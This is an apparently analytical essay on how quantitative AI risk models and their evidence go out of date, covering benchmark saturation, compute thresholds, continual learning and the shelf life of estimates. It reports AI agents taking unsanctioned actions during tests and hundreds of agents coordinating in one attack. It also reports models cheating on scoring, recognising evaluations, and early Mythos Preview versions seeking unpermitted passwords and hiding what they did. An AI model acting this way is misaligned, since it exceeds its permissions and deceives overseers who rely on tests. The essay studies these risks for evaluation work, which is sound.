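The two middle probabilities need separate estimates. Anthropic found three incidents in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000, whereas AISI found unsanctioned actions in one run out of 12. AISI's rate is almost 4,000 times Anthropic's, but the two aren't comparable because AISI's comes from one challenge in which every agent had internet access, while Anthropic's covers a large collection of tests in which access opened up by mistake. An average of the two rates wouldn't describe either situation.

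Suppose that a developer makes a million runs a year, that 0.1% of them can reach outside systems by accident, and that AISI's 8% applies to those. There would be 80 incidents a year, or eight if better isolation reduced accidental access to 0.01% of runs. The million runs and the 0.1% are invented, and the 8% is probably too high for most systems, since nearly all the actions came from Mythos 5. Unlike a model that starts with criminals, a model with this branch can show how much better isolation would reduce the number of incidents.

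The branch also changes when a risk estimate has to be ready, because one finished only on release day comes too late for training and internal tests. Many safety rules take effect at release, on the assumption that the public is not exposed before then. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that release is no longer the important barrier, because a capable system with the wrong goals would already cause harm during training or internal tests. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* quotes him in a report on testers who sometimes get days instead of weeks to examine a new system. The July attack supports him on timing, but release still matters because it determines how many people can misuse a system.

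More test runs reduce uncertainty about an agent, but each run also gives it another opportunity to do damage, so testing can add to the risk it is supposed to measure. A risk model that treats tests only as a source of information will lead its users to run too many of the most dangerous tests, or at least to spend too little on isolating them.

### Many agents acting together

The ransomware formula treats attempts as separate events, as do most benchmarks, which give one agent one task and record whether it succeeds. The agents at OpenAI pooled their work. METR found that they reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some agents risked failing their own task by running experiments to get information for the others. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active. Of the 30 agents METR sampled, 9 had received work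 that originated with the coordinator.

These figures are approximate because a small fraction of the activity was missing from METR's data, and the agents left so much material that METR had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents it describes as often unreliable. But the main finding, that hundreds of agents took part in one attack, does not depend on exact counts.

Suppose 1,000 agents each have a 1% chance of joining an attack. If each chooses independently, about 10 will join. If they are in contact and all follow the same lead, nobody joins 99% of the time and all 1,000 join the other 1%. If the attack only works with at least 100 participants, the risk is practically zero in the first case and 1% in the second. The average number of participants is 10 in both cases, so a modeller can't tell from the average which risk estimate is right.

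To repair this, the model needs a variable for whether agents can communicate or leave things for one another, and capability estimates from groups as well as single agents. Running the agents at different times may not be enough. According to Scientific American, some of AISI's agents left behind accounts and materials that later agents could have reused, so even runs on different days were not fully independent.

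### Why training compute predicts less than it did

Lawmakers chose training compute, the number of mathematical operations used to train a system, to decide which AI systems deserve scrutiny before anyone has tested them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced models, applies above 10²⁶. For years, training compute was a good guide to capability, because developers improved their systems mainly by training larger ones on more data.

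Reasoning systems have weakened that link. These systems write out a long series of intermediate steps before answering, and their developers train them to use those steps well by rewarding correct results. Their performance depends partly on inference compute, the computing they do while working on an answer. Two users of the same system can get quite different capabilities from it if one pays for more steps or attempts.

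The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released about five months earlier. GPT-5 was still more capable, which Epoch attributed to OpenAI putting its effort into teaching a smaller model to reason. This is an outside estimate, because OpenAI doesn't publish the figures, and Epoch expected the next generation to use more training compute again. But a risk model that used training compute as its key risk indicator would have assigned GPT-5 less uplift than GPT-4.5, getting even the direction of the change wrong.

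A legal threshold is more robust than that, because it only has to separate systems that need a closer look from those that don't. Two systems far above the threshold can swap places in capability without changing what the law requires of either. The threshold fails when a system trained to just below it becomes as capable as systems above it through good reasoning or extra compute at run time. The AI Act partly allows for this, since the European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model that falls below it.

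Success rates measured at several stated budgets are a better indicator for a risk model than a rate measured at only one. Suppose a system succeeds at one step of an attack 20% of the time if the attacker spends $10 on computing, 40% at $100 and 60% at $1,000. A risk model based only on the $10 tests would assign every attacker a 20% chance, although a well-funded group would have a 60% chance. If the price of computing fell to a tenth within a year, an attacker with $10 would succeed 40% of the time. The success rate at that budget would have doubled without anyone training a new system, so an update triggered only by major releases would miss the change. Testing at several budgets costs more, and the most informative tests are the most expensive.

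### Systems that keep learning after the test

Developers today normally train a system, freeze its weights (the internal numbers that training adjusts), have the frozen version evaluated and then release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) argues that safety testing depends on this freeze. Because users get the same version that evaluators tested, the results apply until the developer's next update. If a system adjusted its weights while serving users, after some months nobody would be using the version that evaluators tested.

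The essay illustrates this with an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety tests. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, and most of them have legitimate reasons, so it learns that giving in tends to satisfy people. No one has attacked it or intended these changes. A more basic problem is that the same weights hold both its skills and its safety training, and neural networks tend to overwrite old learning with new.

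Suppose the assistant fulfils 1% of harmful requests when evaluators test it, and this share doubles every two months as it learns after release. After six months it fulfils 8%. A risk estimate that multiplies by the original 1% is then too low by a factor of eight, although the developer has released nothing new. The growth rate is invented, and a well-designed system might instead learn to refuse more reliably. An evaluation before release could not show which would happen.

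For the most advanced general-purpose systems, this is still a warning about the future. In January 2026 the essay described continual learning at scale as some way off, even by the standards of AI forecasts. Narrower systems have learned continually for years. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, give the example of Netflix's recommendations, which adapt to what users watch. They interviewed 26 experts in 2022 about assessing AI systems that change, and distinguish between changes that happen by accident, through updates and by design.

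Their cases also suggest that fixing a model's weights does less to keep an evaluation valid than the Oxford essay implies, because the world around the model can change. The grocery service Instacart had a system for suggesting replacements for out-of-stock products, and assessors had found it reliable. In March 2020 its accuracy fell from 93% to 61%, because the pandemic had changed what people bought. The property company Zillow lost $304 million after an algorithm, which nobody had adjusted to a changing market, overvalued houses.

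Memory falls somewhere between the two. The essay sets it aside because looking up a stored note leaves the weights unchanged and a developer can delete a harmful note, whereas nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful habit from the weights. This distinction is useful for repairing a system but matters less for estimating risk, since the agents at OpenAI became more capable by sharing what they had found, which requires no change to the weights. An evaluation should therefore cover whatever the system can store and read back later.

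The essay proposes limits on how far a system may drift from its tested state, logs of what it has learned, a separation between parts that learn and parts that hold safety behaviour, and continuous monitoring. It says none of these is fully developed. A system that learns from everything it encounters also learns from frequent tests, so it may get better at passing them without becoming safer. Frozen systems can also behave differently when they recognise a test. A more promising approach, according to the essay, is to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each round of learning, but the tools for this don't exist yet.

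A risk model can set a limit on drift that triggers an update. For example, its owner could send the AI system a fresh sample of harmful requests each month and review the risk model if the share the system fulfils has doubled. Detecting a doubling takes many requests when the share is small. The owner needs about 2,300 requests in each round to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1% to 2% at the usual 5% significance level.

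### Snapshots and moving opponents

A risk model with a fixed structure can fail even when the systems stay the same and the attackers are human. Jackson and colleagues describe most current models as snapshots that show one likely route of attack against defenders whose behavior is assumed. Real attackers and defenders respond to each other, both during an attack that lasts days or weeks and from one month to the next. Murray and colleagues mention the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to encrypt its victims' files as well as steal them and now increasingly just steals them, a change that need not have involved AI. A model that treats successful encryption as a required step no longer fits such attacks.

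Murray and colleagues left defenders' responses out of their models because they expected attackers to adopt AI faster. That may be reasonable for a twelve-month estimate, but the omission matters more over longer periods, and its effect is hard to predict. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue. A flaw joins the queue when someone discovers it and leaves when a defender patches it or an attacker exploits it. The paper finds that the rate of successful attacks can rise even if AI speeds up attack and defence equally.

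Suppose people discover 100 flaws a year and attackers exploit 20% of them before a patch arrives, which makes 20 successful attacks. If AI doubles the speed of discovery, patching and exploitation, attackers still exploit 20% of the flaws before a patch arrives, but there are now 200 flaws and 40 successful attacks a year. A snapshot that tracked only the percentage exploited would show no change. The increase in attacks would shrink if discoverers began to run out of flaws, which this example ignores.

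*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) adds that attackers gather around a flaw for as long as it stays unpatched. If one new attacker takes an interest each week, and each active attacker draws in another every two weeks on average, the expected number of attackers is about 13 after four weeks and 107 after eight. Patching after four weeks instead of eight therefore reduces the expected number by a factor of about eight. The paper also considers a version in which interest surges and then fades, where patching a month sooner may achieve little if most attackers have already moved on.

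Evidence on how AI defenders perform is limited and mixed. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes tests in which an AI attacker faced an AI defender that had a 30-minute head start. On a network of 13 machines, the attacker won against both defenders tested, taking full control of 6 machines against one and 11 against the other. On a different network of 15 machines, it gained control of none against either defender. The network made more difference than the choice of defender, and there are too few results for a modeller to estimate a general effect of AI defenders.

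Jackson and colleagues discuss several ways to put such dynamics into a model. One is to index the variables by time, so that the network contains a separate copy of each for every month. The quality of email filters in March can then influence attackers' methods in April, which influence the filters in May. This represents feedback without creating a loop, which a Bayesian network cannot contain. Another is to add a defender response function, which specifies how strongly defenders react, for example how much patching speeds up after a wave of attacks. A third is agent-based simulation, in which a computer simulates the decisions of many separate attackers and defenders. This can reveal group effects that no single equation describes.

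All of these need more numbers. A variable with four possible states and three influences, each also with four states, needs 192 probabilities. Adding the variable's own state in the previous month as a fourth influence raises that to 768. Modellers usually keep this manageable by assuming that the same rules apply every month. But rapid progress in AI is a reason to doubt that assumption, so they are simplifying the part of the model that most needs to be right. Jackson and colleagues warn that extra parameters can add more uncertainty than they remove.

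A simulation would not have revealed the July attack by itself either. It works out the consequences of its builders' rules, and builders who believed that the agents were isolated would have simulated isolated agents. Dynamic structure helps with feedback that the modeller already knows about. In cybersecurity, patching time is a good candidate for dynamic modelling because records exist and the effect may be large. Where there is no data on how the two sides respond to each other, a static model with frequent revisions is probably a better use of the same effort, though participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop doubted that the field has the resources to keep up even with frequent revisions.

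### Whether anyone had foreseen these routes

A defender of existing risk models could reply that little of this was new. Researchers had written for years about AI systems that escape human control, and Murray and colleagues name loss of control of powerful autonomous systems as a risk, although their nine models cover only misuse by people. On this view, the threat models were sound, and the quantified models covered fewer of the risks because nobody had defensible numbers for the rest.

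The reply is right about the general idea. Jackson and colleagues describe research on loss of control as mostly qualitative, with few methods for assigning probabilities to its scenarios, so the missing numbers reflect the state of the field more than a failure to imagine the risk. But the details still surprised one of the people who investigated the attack, who calls it an absolutely wild incident and a major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. If a specialist in this kind of risk was surprised, a general warning that agents might one day act on their own had not prepared people for hundreds of them cooperating during a test.

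A warning also has to be specific enough for events to contradict it. A long list of everything that might go wrong will contain something close to whatever incident comes next. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, published in October 2026, ends with nine predictions about how such an attack may occur. Because they are falsifiable, they are more useful to a modeller than a longer list.

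Leaving a foreseen route out of the calculation has the same effect as estimating its harm at zero, which is usually worse than a rough guess. A quick alternative is to ask how large the omitted harm would have to be to change the decision. If the earlier estimate is $144 million a year and the limit is $500 million, an omitted route matters if it could add more than $356 million. Experts who cannot estimate the harm from runaway agents to within a factor of ten may still be able to say whether it could plausibly exceed that amount. If they can't rule that out, the regulator should not treat the $144 million estimate as grounds for approval.

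## How the evidence behind a risk model loses its value

Even if a risk model contains the right causes, its numbers come from tests and studies that go out of date. A test can stop distinguishing between AI systems, and a study can describe systems that hardly anyone still uses. The nine cyber models of Murray and colleagues are a good example because the team published the benchmark scores behind its estimates.

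### From a benchmark score to a parameter

Murray and colleagues considered 24 cybersecurity benchmarks and kept two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others for using multiple-choice questions or relying on a language model to grade the answers. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people for reporting them.

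The team linked each uncertain parameter to one of two benchmarks. It generally used Cybench for steps that require cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve breaking into software in everyday use. The small-firm ransomware model had ten parameters and each benchmark had five tasks, so each expert had to provide 50 sets of estimates.

To look up the value for a real AI system, a modeller converts the system's benchmark score into the hardest task it can be expected to solve. In October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best Cybench score the team used, 55%, which corresponded to a puzzle called Labyrinth Linguist. The best BountyBench score was 12.5%. The team also calculated the risk from a hypothetical AI system that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks. Expected harm was again much higher than with the October 2025 systems.

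Some of these links are weak. The team found no suitable benchmark for social engineering (tricking people rather than machines), so it used the same two benchmarks and assumed that progress on hacking tasks gives some indication of progress in deception.

### Cybench reaches its maximum

By April 2026 the imagined system existed, at least as measured by Cybench. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview (a developer's report on its tests of a new model), Anthropic reports a score of 100%, meaning that the model solved each of 35 puzzles in all ten attempts. The card's chart, transcribed in *Section 3*, shows Claude Opus 4.5 at 89% and Claude Opus 4.6 already at 100%. Some of the rise from 55% may come from changes to the test, since Anthropic left out five puzzles and corrected grading errors that had marked right answers as wrong. Even so, Anthropic no longer considers Cybench informative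 enough about the best systems.

The map now assigns Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview the same value for any parameter attached to Cybench. Harder tests separate the two models. On CyberGym, where a system has to trigger a known flaw in real software, Anthropic reports 67% for Opus 4.6 and 83% for Mythos Preview. *Overview*, a summary of the same card, gives 15.2% for Opus 4.6 and 84% for Mythos Preview on a test built from flaws in the Firefox browser.

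The 84% Firefox result is not the chance of breaking into somebody's browser, because the test ran without the process sandbox, one of the browser's main defences. Almost every successful run also used the same two flaws, so the 250 runs provide much less independent evidence than 250 unrelated tests would. Mythos Preview still did better than the older models when Anthropic removed those two flaws, so the gap between them is real.

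A saturated benchmark can miss small differences that a long attack magnifies. Suppose one system solves 98% of tasks of a certain kind and another solves 99.9%. On a 40-task benchmark, the first has a 45% chance of a perfect score and the second a 96% chance, so they will often get the same score. In an attack with 32 independent steps of similar difficulty, the first succeeds 52% of the time and the second 97%.

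Saturation also confused the public debate about Mythos Preview. Some commentators pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored about as well on many cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) attributes the similar scores partly to scores being close to the maximum on some benchmarks and partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, including newer ones, and estimates that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 three months ahead (1 to 5).

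The highest achievable score on a benchmark can be well below 100%. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI that only 60–70% of its flaws allow the kind of attack the benchmark requires. A system that scores 60% may therefore have almost nothing left to solve, and a modeller who waits for scores of 95% before replacing the benchmark will never replace it.

Closely bunched scores can be a sign that a benchmark is losing its value as evidence. In Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026), a benchmark for finding and patching security bugs, the top nine systems in early November 2026 scored between 74.6% and 80.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.9% at $5.11 per test, and MiMo V2.6 Flash scored 75.4% at 5 cents. The scores alone don't show whether the systems are about equally good at this work or the remaining tasks are faulty or far too hard. If the systems are about equally good, the low-cost system's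 score matters for a risk model.

An indicator can also rise while the risk stays the same. Amin Karbasi, Cisco's chief AI scientist, told Axios that if every system scores 95%, companies may be training on the benchmark. Memorising the answers to 40 puzzles would raise a system's score without making it more dangerous to a company whose network contains none of those puzzles.

BountyBench has lost value for a different reason. Developers have turned to other tests, and Anthropic singles out ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz, Firefox 147 and ExploitGym among the cyber evaluations in its September 2026 system card. The best scores in *BountyBench* (2025) were 12.5% for detecting a flaw, 67.5% for exploiting one and 90% for patching one, so the 12.5% that Murray and colleagues used left plenty of room for improvement. But if nobody runs new systems on the benchmark, every parameter attached to it stays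 at its 2025 value. Modellers can fix this by running BountyBench themselves, whereas replacing Cybench requires a new round of elicitation.

Saturation is harmless if the parameter has reached its limit too. For example, a small firm with weak security may be as easy for Opus 4.6 to break into as for Mythos Preview. But if a step demands more skill than the benchmark's hardest task, a modeller should treat the parameter value mapped to the top score as a minimum. Replacement benchmarks may not last long either. Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), says that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months."

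### The upper limit of METR's time horizons

A time horizon is a length of time, so it has no maximum score, but METR's tasks limit how long a horizon it can measure. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a skilled human 16 hours or longer, and METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Five tasks provide little evidence about the longest horizons. If a system solves four of them, its true success rate on such tasks could be as low as 34% at 95% confidence, so its 50% horizon could be above or below 16 hours. If it solves all five, the true rate could still be as low as 55%. It could also be close to 100%, in which case the horizon might be days or months, and none of the tasks are long enough to determine which.

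Cheating is a second problem. In some runs, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, for instance by exploiting a weakness in the scoring. METR's estimate for the system is 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Another way of scoring them gives 71 hours.

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If capability doubles every four months, that gap equals about 18 months of progress, so the choice of scoring rule changes the figure more than a year of new releases does. A parameter proportional to the time horizon would vary by the full factor of 24. A parameter that responds as weakly as the number of attempts in the earlier example (b = 0.29) would vary by a factor of about 2.5.

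Which figure a risk model should use depends on what kind of cheating took place. An agent that reaches a goal by an unintended route has shown a skill that a cyber risk model should count, because real attackers have no rules to follow. An agent that passes by finding the answer key has shown much less, because a real target, such as a bank's network, has no answer key. A single published horizon doesn't show which kind of cheating took place.

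### A biology trial and its delay

The most relevant evidence about uplift comes from experiments in which people attempt a realistic task with and without AI, and these experiments are slow. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) describes a randomised trial that ran from June to August 2025, with 153 novices who attempted laboratory tasks that together model the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use LLMs and the other had only the internet. The researchers registered their plan in advance, and the assessors did not know who had used an LLM.

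About four people in the LLM group (5.2%) completed the whole workflow, compared with about five in the internet group (6.6%), so the difference means very little. A standard calculation on those counts gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 2.8 for the ratio of the LLM group's completion rate to the internet group's. In a secondary analysis that pooled the individual tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that LLMs made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That range is compatible with LLMs moderately reducing the chance of success or more than doubling it.

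Hong and colleagues published their results in February 2026, about six months after the trial ended. By then Google had released Gemini 3 Pro, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, none of which the participants had used.

Part of the time a result stays valid passes before anyone can read it. Suppose capability doubles every 4.7 months, as in AISI's cyber estimate, and a decision can tolerate a twofold error. If uplift grows in proportion to capability, the result stays valid for only 4.7 months and is out of date before publication. If b is 0.29, it stays valid for 16 months, the last ten of them after publication. Progress in biology may be faster or slower than in hacking, and nobody has measured b for laboratory work, so these figures only illustrate how much the delay matters.

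Some of that delay is unavoidable, because people need weeks to learn laboratory techniques and researchers need time to check their analysis. Benchmarks take days, but the trial's results are a reason not to rely on them alone. LLMs did well on biology benchmarks in 2025, but they did not clearly help novices finish the work. Modellers can use the trial as a reference point for roughly how much uplift systems with mid-2025 capabilities provided, then use faster tests to help estimate how much that has changed.

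### Out of date or wrong

A result is wrong if it misdescribes the systems and people studied, and out of date if it was accurate but the decision now concerns different systems or people. Repeating the study with the same systems would expose a wrong result, but detecting an out-of-date one requires a study of newer systems.

*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of a result going out of date. RAND, a research organisation, had earlier tested whether AI helped people carry out hacking tasks. Participants generally struggled even with AI, and there was no statistically significant uplift. The 2026 study gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a programming agent, running on Sonnet and Opus 4.6, and it solved every one in under an hour. This does not show that the RAND study was mistaken, since that study tested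 people using the LLMs of 2025. The 2026 study measured what an agent can do, so it does not show how much more newer models would have helped those people.

People can also draw a wrong conclusion from a sound study. In August 2025, it was already wrong to conclude from the biology trial that LLMs gave novices no help, because the interval included a doubling. A modeller who entered an uplift of exactly 1 because of that trial would have misread it from the start, and newer systems would make the resulting error larger. The modeller can correct this without a new experiment by entering the interval instead of the point.

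### AI systems that recognise a test

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that AI systems increasingly cheat and recognise when someone is evaluating them. Researchers call the second ability evaluation awareness, and it matters because risk models use behaviour in tests to estimate behaviour in ordinary use. A system that can tell the two apart may behave differently in each.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave AI systems 1,000 prompts and records of interactions, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, meaning that it rated a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real interaction 83% of the time. Guessing would score 0.5, and the human comparison score was 0.92. These results are for 2025 systems, and the experiment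 measured only whether they could recognise a test when asked, not whether they behaved differently when they recognised one.

If systems behave differently when they recognise a test, the effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose a system takes a harmful action in 5% of tasks normally but in only 0.5% when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of 1.4%, which underestimates the 5% rate in ordinary use by a factor of 3.6. Now suppose the next version differs only in recognising 95% of tests. The measured rate falls to about 0.7%, and evaluators would report that harmful behaviour had halved, although the system had only become better at recognising tests.

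Test results can mislead even when the system doesn't recognise the test. Anthropic acknowledges that when it first gave its staff early versions of Mythos Preview, it did not know how much risk they posed. In rare cases, those versions searched for passwords they had no permission to use or hid what they had done. Anthropic's automated behaviour tests had not revealed how severe this could be, because they have trouble imitating the long sessions on networked computers in which it happened.

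Those tests also illustrate how risk can rise even when scores improve. The versions of Mythos Preview that Anthropic used looked safer than Opus 4.6 on every assessment that isolated a model's tendencies. Anthropic still thought Mythos Preview probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released, because a more capable system can do more damage and its users give it more freedom. As a hypothetical example, suppose the rate of harmful actions halves, but unsupervised actions increase fivefold and each harmful action does twice the damage. Expected harm would be five times as high, yet a test that measured only the rate of harmful actions would show an improvement.

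### The disappearing baseline

Estimating uplift requires knowing how people perform without AI. For their cyber models, Murray and colleagues took most of their baseline statistics from roughly the previous two to three years, a period they assume came before criminals widely used AI. They support this assumption with early benchmark results, such as GPT-4o solving only 12.5% of Cybench in May 2024.

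The same method will not work for a model built in 2028, because the latest crime statistics will already include the effect of AI. Suppose criminal groups made 10 attempts a year without AI and make 15 with existing AI systems, and a new system would raise this to 18. A modeller who takes 15 as the baseline will calculate an uplift of 1.2, although AI as a whole would have raised attempts by a factor of 1.8.

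The right baseline depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to release one more system can reasonably compare it with the systems criminals already have, so 1.2 is the right number. But a regulator who wants to know how much AI has contributed to cybercrime needs the 1.8. If ten releases each raise the number of attempts by a fifth, there will be more than six times as many attempts as before the first release. Yet if each modeller starts from the level after the previous release, no single estimate will look alarming.

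Experiments face the same difficulty. METR has run studies that randomly assign software developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. In early 2026 it reported that some developers no longer wanted to take part because they would have to do some of their work without AI. Those who depend most on AI are probably the most likely to decline, which would make the estimated benefit too low.

Nobody can collect this evidence later. A researcher in 2028 could forbid the control group to use AI, but would then be measuring people who had lost a tool they learned their skills with, rather than people who had never had it. Even an internet-only group is hard to define once search engines answer questions with AI. The results from the biology trial's internet group may therefore stay useful longer than those from its LLM group, as a record of what novices could do in the summer of 2025.

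This is a reason to measure human performance now in fields where few people use AI yet, even if nobody has a risk model ready to use the results. RAND's retest shows why the test materials are also worth keeping. Researchers can give an old task to a new AI system at any time if they still have the task and a record of how people once did on it.

### Shorter access and longer tests

Better evidence takes more time to gather, but some testers have less time. Testers told Axios that access before release has shrunk from weeks to days in some cases. They also said that they often share a single connection to the new system with other testers, and that they soon reach the developer's usage cap and cannot run large evaluations. These are individual accounts, and they do not show how common the problem is. Chan blames the voluntary nature of the arrangement, in which testers have to stay on good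 terms with the companies they examine.

Less testing time leaves more uncertainty about how often a system behaves harmfully. Suppose each run takes 12 hours and the tester can have five going at once. The tester can then complete 30 runs in three days or 210 in three weeks. If the system does nothing harmful in any of them, the true rate of harmful behaviour could still be as high as 9.5% after the short test, compared with 1.4% after the long one. A risk model based on the short test should therefore have a much wider distribution, even if both tests produced a score of zero.

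Longer tasks would raise the ceiling on what benchmarks and time-horizon estimates can measure. They would also capture more of the behaviour that Anthropic missed, which appeared only in long sessions. But if the time horizon doubles every four months, a test suite whose longest reliable tasks take 64 hours instead of 16 stays useful for only eight more months. Longer tasks are also expensive to time with human experts. Having three experts do each of 50 tasks of 64 hours would take 9,600 hours of skilled work. Each run also takes longer, so a tester with a fixed number of days can complete fewer runs, which makes the estimate less precise.

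Secret tasks reduce the problem of memorised answers, but they are expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular benchmark, based on serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against governments that want to use them. At those prices, a benchmark the size of Cybench would cost $2 million to $4 million. Each task would also stop being secret as soon as someone else published the flaw.

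Open-ended tests, such as asking a system to find as many flaws as it can in real software, have no maximum score, but their results depend on much more than the system. After Anthropic gave selected companies access to Mythos Preview, the number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. Epoch AI cautions that spending on the search also rose sharply, with up to $100 million in credits from Anthropic, so earlier systems might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used data-transfer tool whose code had already been heavily checked, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. To use such counts as an indicator, a modeller would need to record how much money went into each search and how thoroughly others had already searched the same code.

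## How long past risk estimates lasted and which parts outlived them

The formulas in earlier sections predict how long an estimate should last if capability grows at a given rate. We can check these predictions against old estimates by looking up what replaced them and when. Medical researchers have done this systematically in their field. For AI there are only scattered cases, and in most of them something besides the technology also changed.

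### A survival analysis of medical reviews

A systematic review collects the studies on a question, such as whether a drug prevents strokes, and usually combines their results into one estimate. In *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007), Shojania and colleagues followed 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005. Each covered a specific drug, device or procedure and used only trials that assigned patients to treatments at random or nearly so.

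For every review, the team looked for the first sign that it needed updating. The numerical signs were a main result gaining or losing statistical significance, or an effect size changing by at least half. Other signs were changes in what experts wrote about the treatment, such as reports of a newly discovered harm. Shojania (2007) gives the detailed criteria. The team compared each review with newer analyses, guidelines, textbooks and pivotal trials. A trial counted as pivotal if it was at least three times as large as any earlier trial or appeared in one of five leading medical journals.

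Many reviews still showed no such sign when the study ended, so researchers knew only that these reviews had lasted at least that long. Survival analysis, which statisticians developed for studying deaths, can use this partial information. Suppose a researcher follows ten AI risk estimates. Two expire in month 4, so 80% survive. Three others are only six months old and still valid when the study ends, so the researcher stops counting them at month 6 and has five left. One of the five expires in month 9, which leaves 80% × 4/5 = 64%. Two of the remaining four expire in month 12, which leaves 32%. The median shelf life is 12 months, because that is when survival falls below half. Averaging only the five estimates that expired would give 8.2 months, which is too short because it ignores the estimates that held up.

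Shojania and colleagues found a sign that the review was out of date for 57 of the 100 reviews, and the median survival was 5.5 years (95% interval 4.6 to 7.6). Seven reviews were already out of date when they were published, and the total rose to 15 within a year and 23 within two years. About 9% of the reviews that were still current expired in each of those two years, so the delay before publication had put almost as many reviews out of date as a year of new research did.

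Reviews on heart and circulatory disease went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of the others. Reviews whose original trials had conflicting results went out of date at about twice the rate of those whose trials had consistent results. If the same is true of risk models, wide disagreement among experts at the start is a reason to expect a model to go out of date sooner. The study is limited because its sample came from reviews that a journal had selected for doctors, and because no specialists in each treatment judged whether an update was needed.

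### What an AI version would need

No well-known study has measured how long AI risk estimates lasted or which parts outlived them. A researcher would first need a list of estimates chosen regardless of how they turned out, such as every risk rating that the largest AI companies published in 2025. The researcher would also have to define failure in advance. If an estimate fails when the decision based on it would change, the researcher needs a record of that decision. A change in the risk model's structure could also count as a failure, even if the numbers stayed the same.

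Somebody would then have to check every estimate regularly, including those that nobody has questioned. In medicine, much of this work is adding new trials to an old calculation. Few AI risk estimates can be updated this way. A company's verdict that a risk is "very low", for example, contains no number to recalculate. The cyber models of Murray and colleagues are an exception, because anyone with a new benchmark score can look up new parameter values.

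How long an estimate lasts also depends on the date from which it is counted. Only 4% of the medical reviews expired within a year of the end of their search for studies, compared with 15% within a year of publication, because they had already aged before they were published. AI companies publish faster than medical journals, but their subject also changes faster. Since July 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has allowed its risk reports to describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication. That is about a fifth of the 4.7 months that AISI estimated cyber capability takes to double.

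### Six estimates and their replacements

The cases in the table are too few to give a median, and all of them are here because somebody changed something.

| Estimate | What replaced it | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| RAND, January 2024: no measurable help from LLMs in planning a biological attack | RAND, June 2025: current AI models increase biological weapons risk | 17 months |
| Anthropic, October 2025: misalignment risk "very low" | August 2026: "low" | 9½ months |
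| AISI, November 2025: cyber capability doubles every 8 months | February 2026: every 4.7 months | 3 months |
| OpenAI, February 2026: "High" is its highest cyber rating for any model | September 2026: "Critical" | 7 months |
| Anthropic, February 2026: biological weapons risk "very low" | August 2026: February's risk was really "low" | 6 months |
| Anthropic, February 2026: definition of its threshold for automated research | New wording in April and again in July 2026 | 5 weeks, then 14 weeks |

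These intervals don't cleanly measure how fast changes in AI made an estimate obsolete, because the AI system, the method, the definitions and the assessor can all change between two estimates. One way to separate the effects of system and method is to apply the new method to the old system, but developers rarely publish that result. Suppose a developer scores its risk at 10 in February and 45 in August. If the August method gives 18 for February's system, the new method raised the score by a factor of 1.8 and the new system raised it by a factor of 2.5, which together make the total increase of 4.5 times.

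Anthropic uses automatic filters meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from those chats from May 2025 until April 2026. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its verdict on the biological weapons risk in February from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on the August report. This change did not require any progress in AI. The February estimate was already wrong when it appeared, so its shelf life was zero, whatever interval the table suggests.

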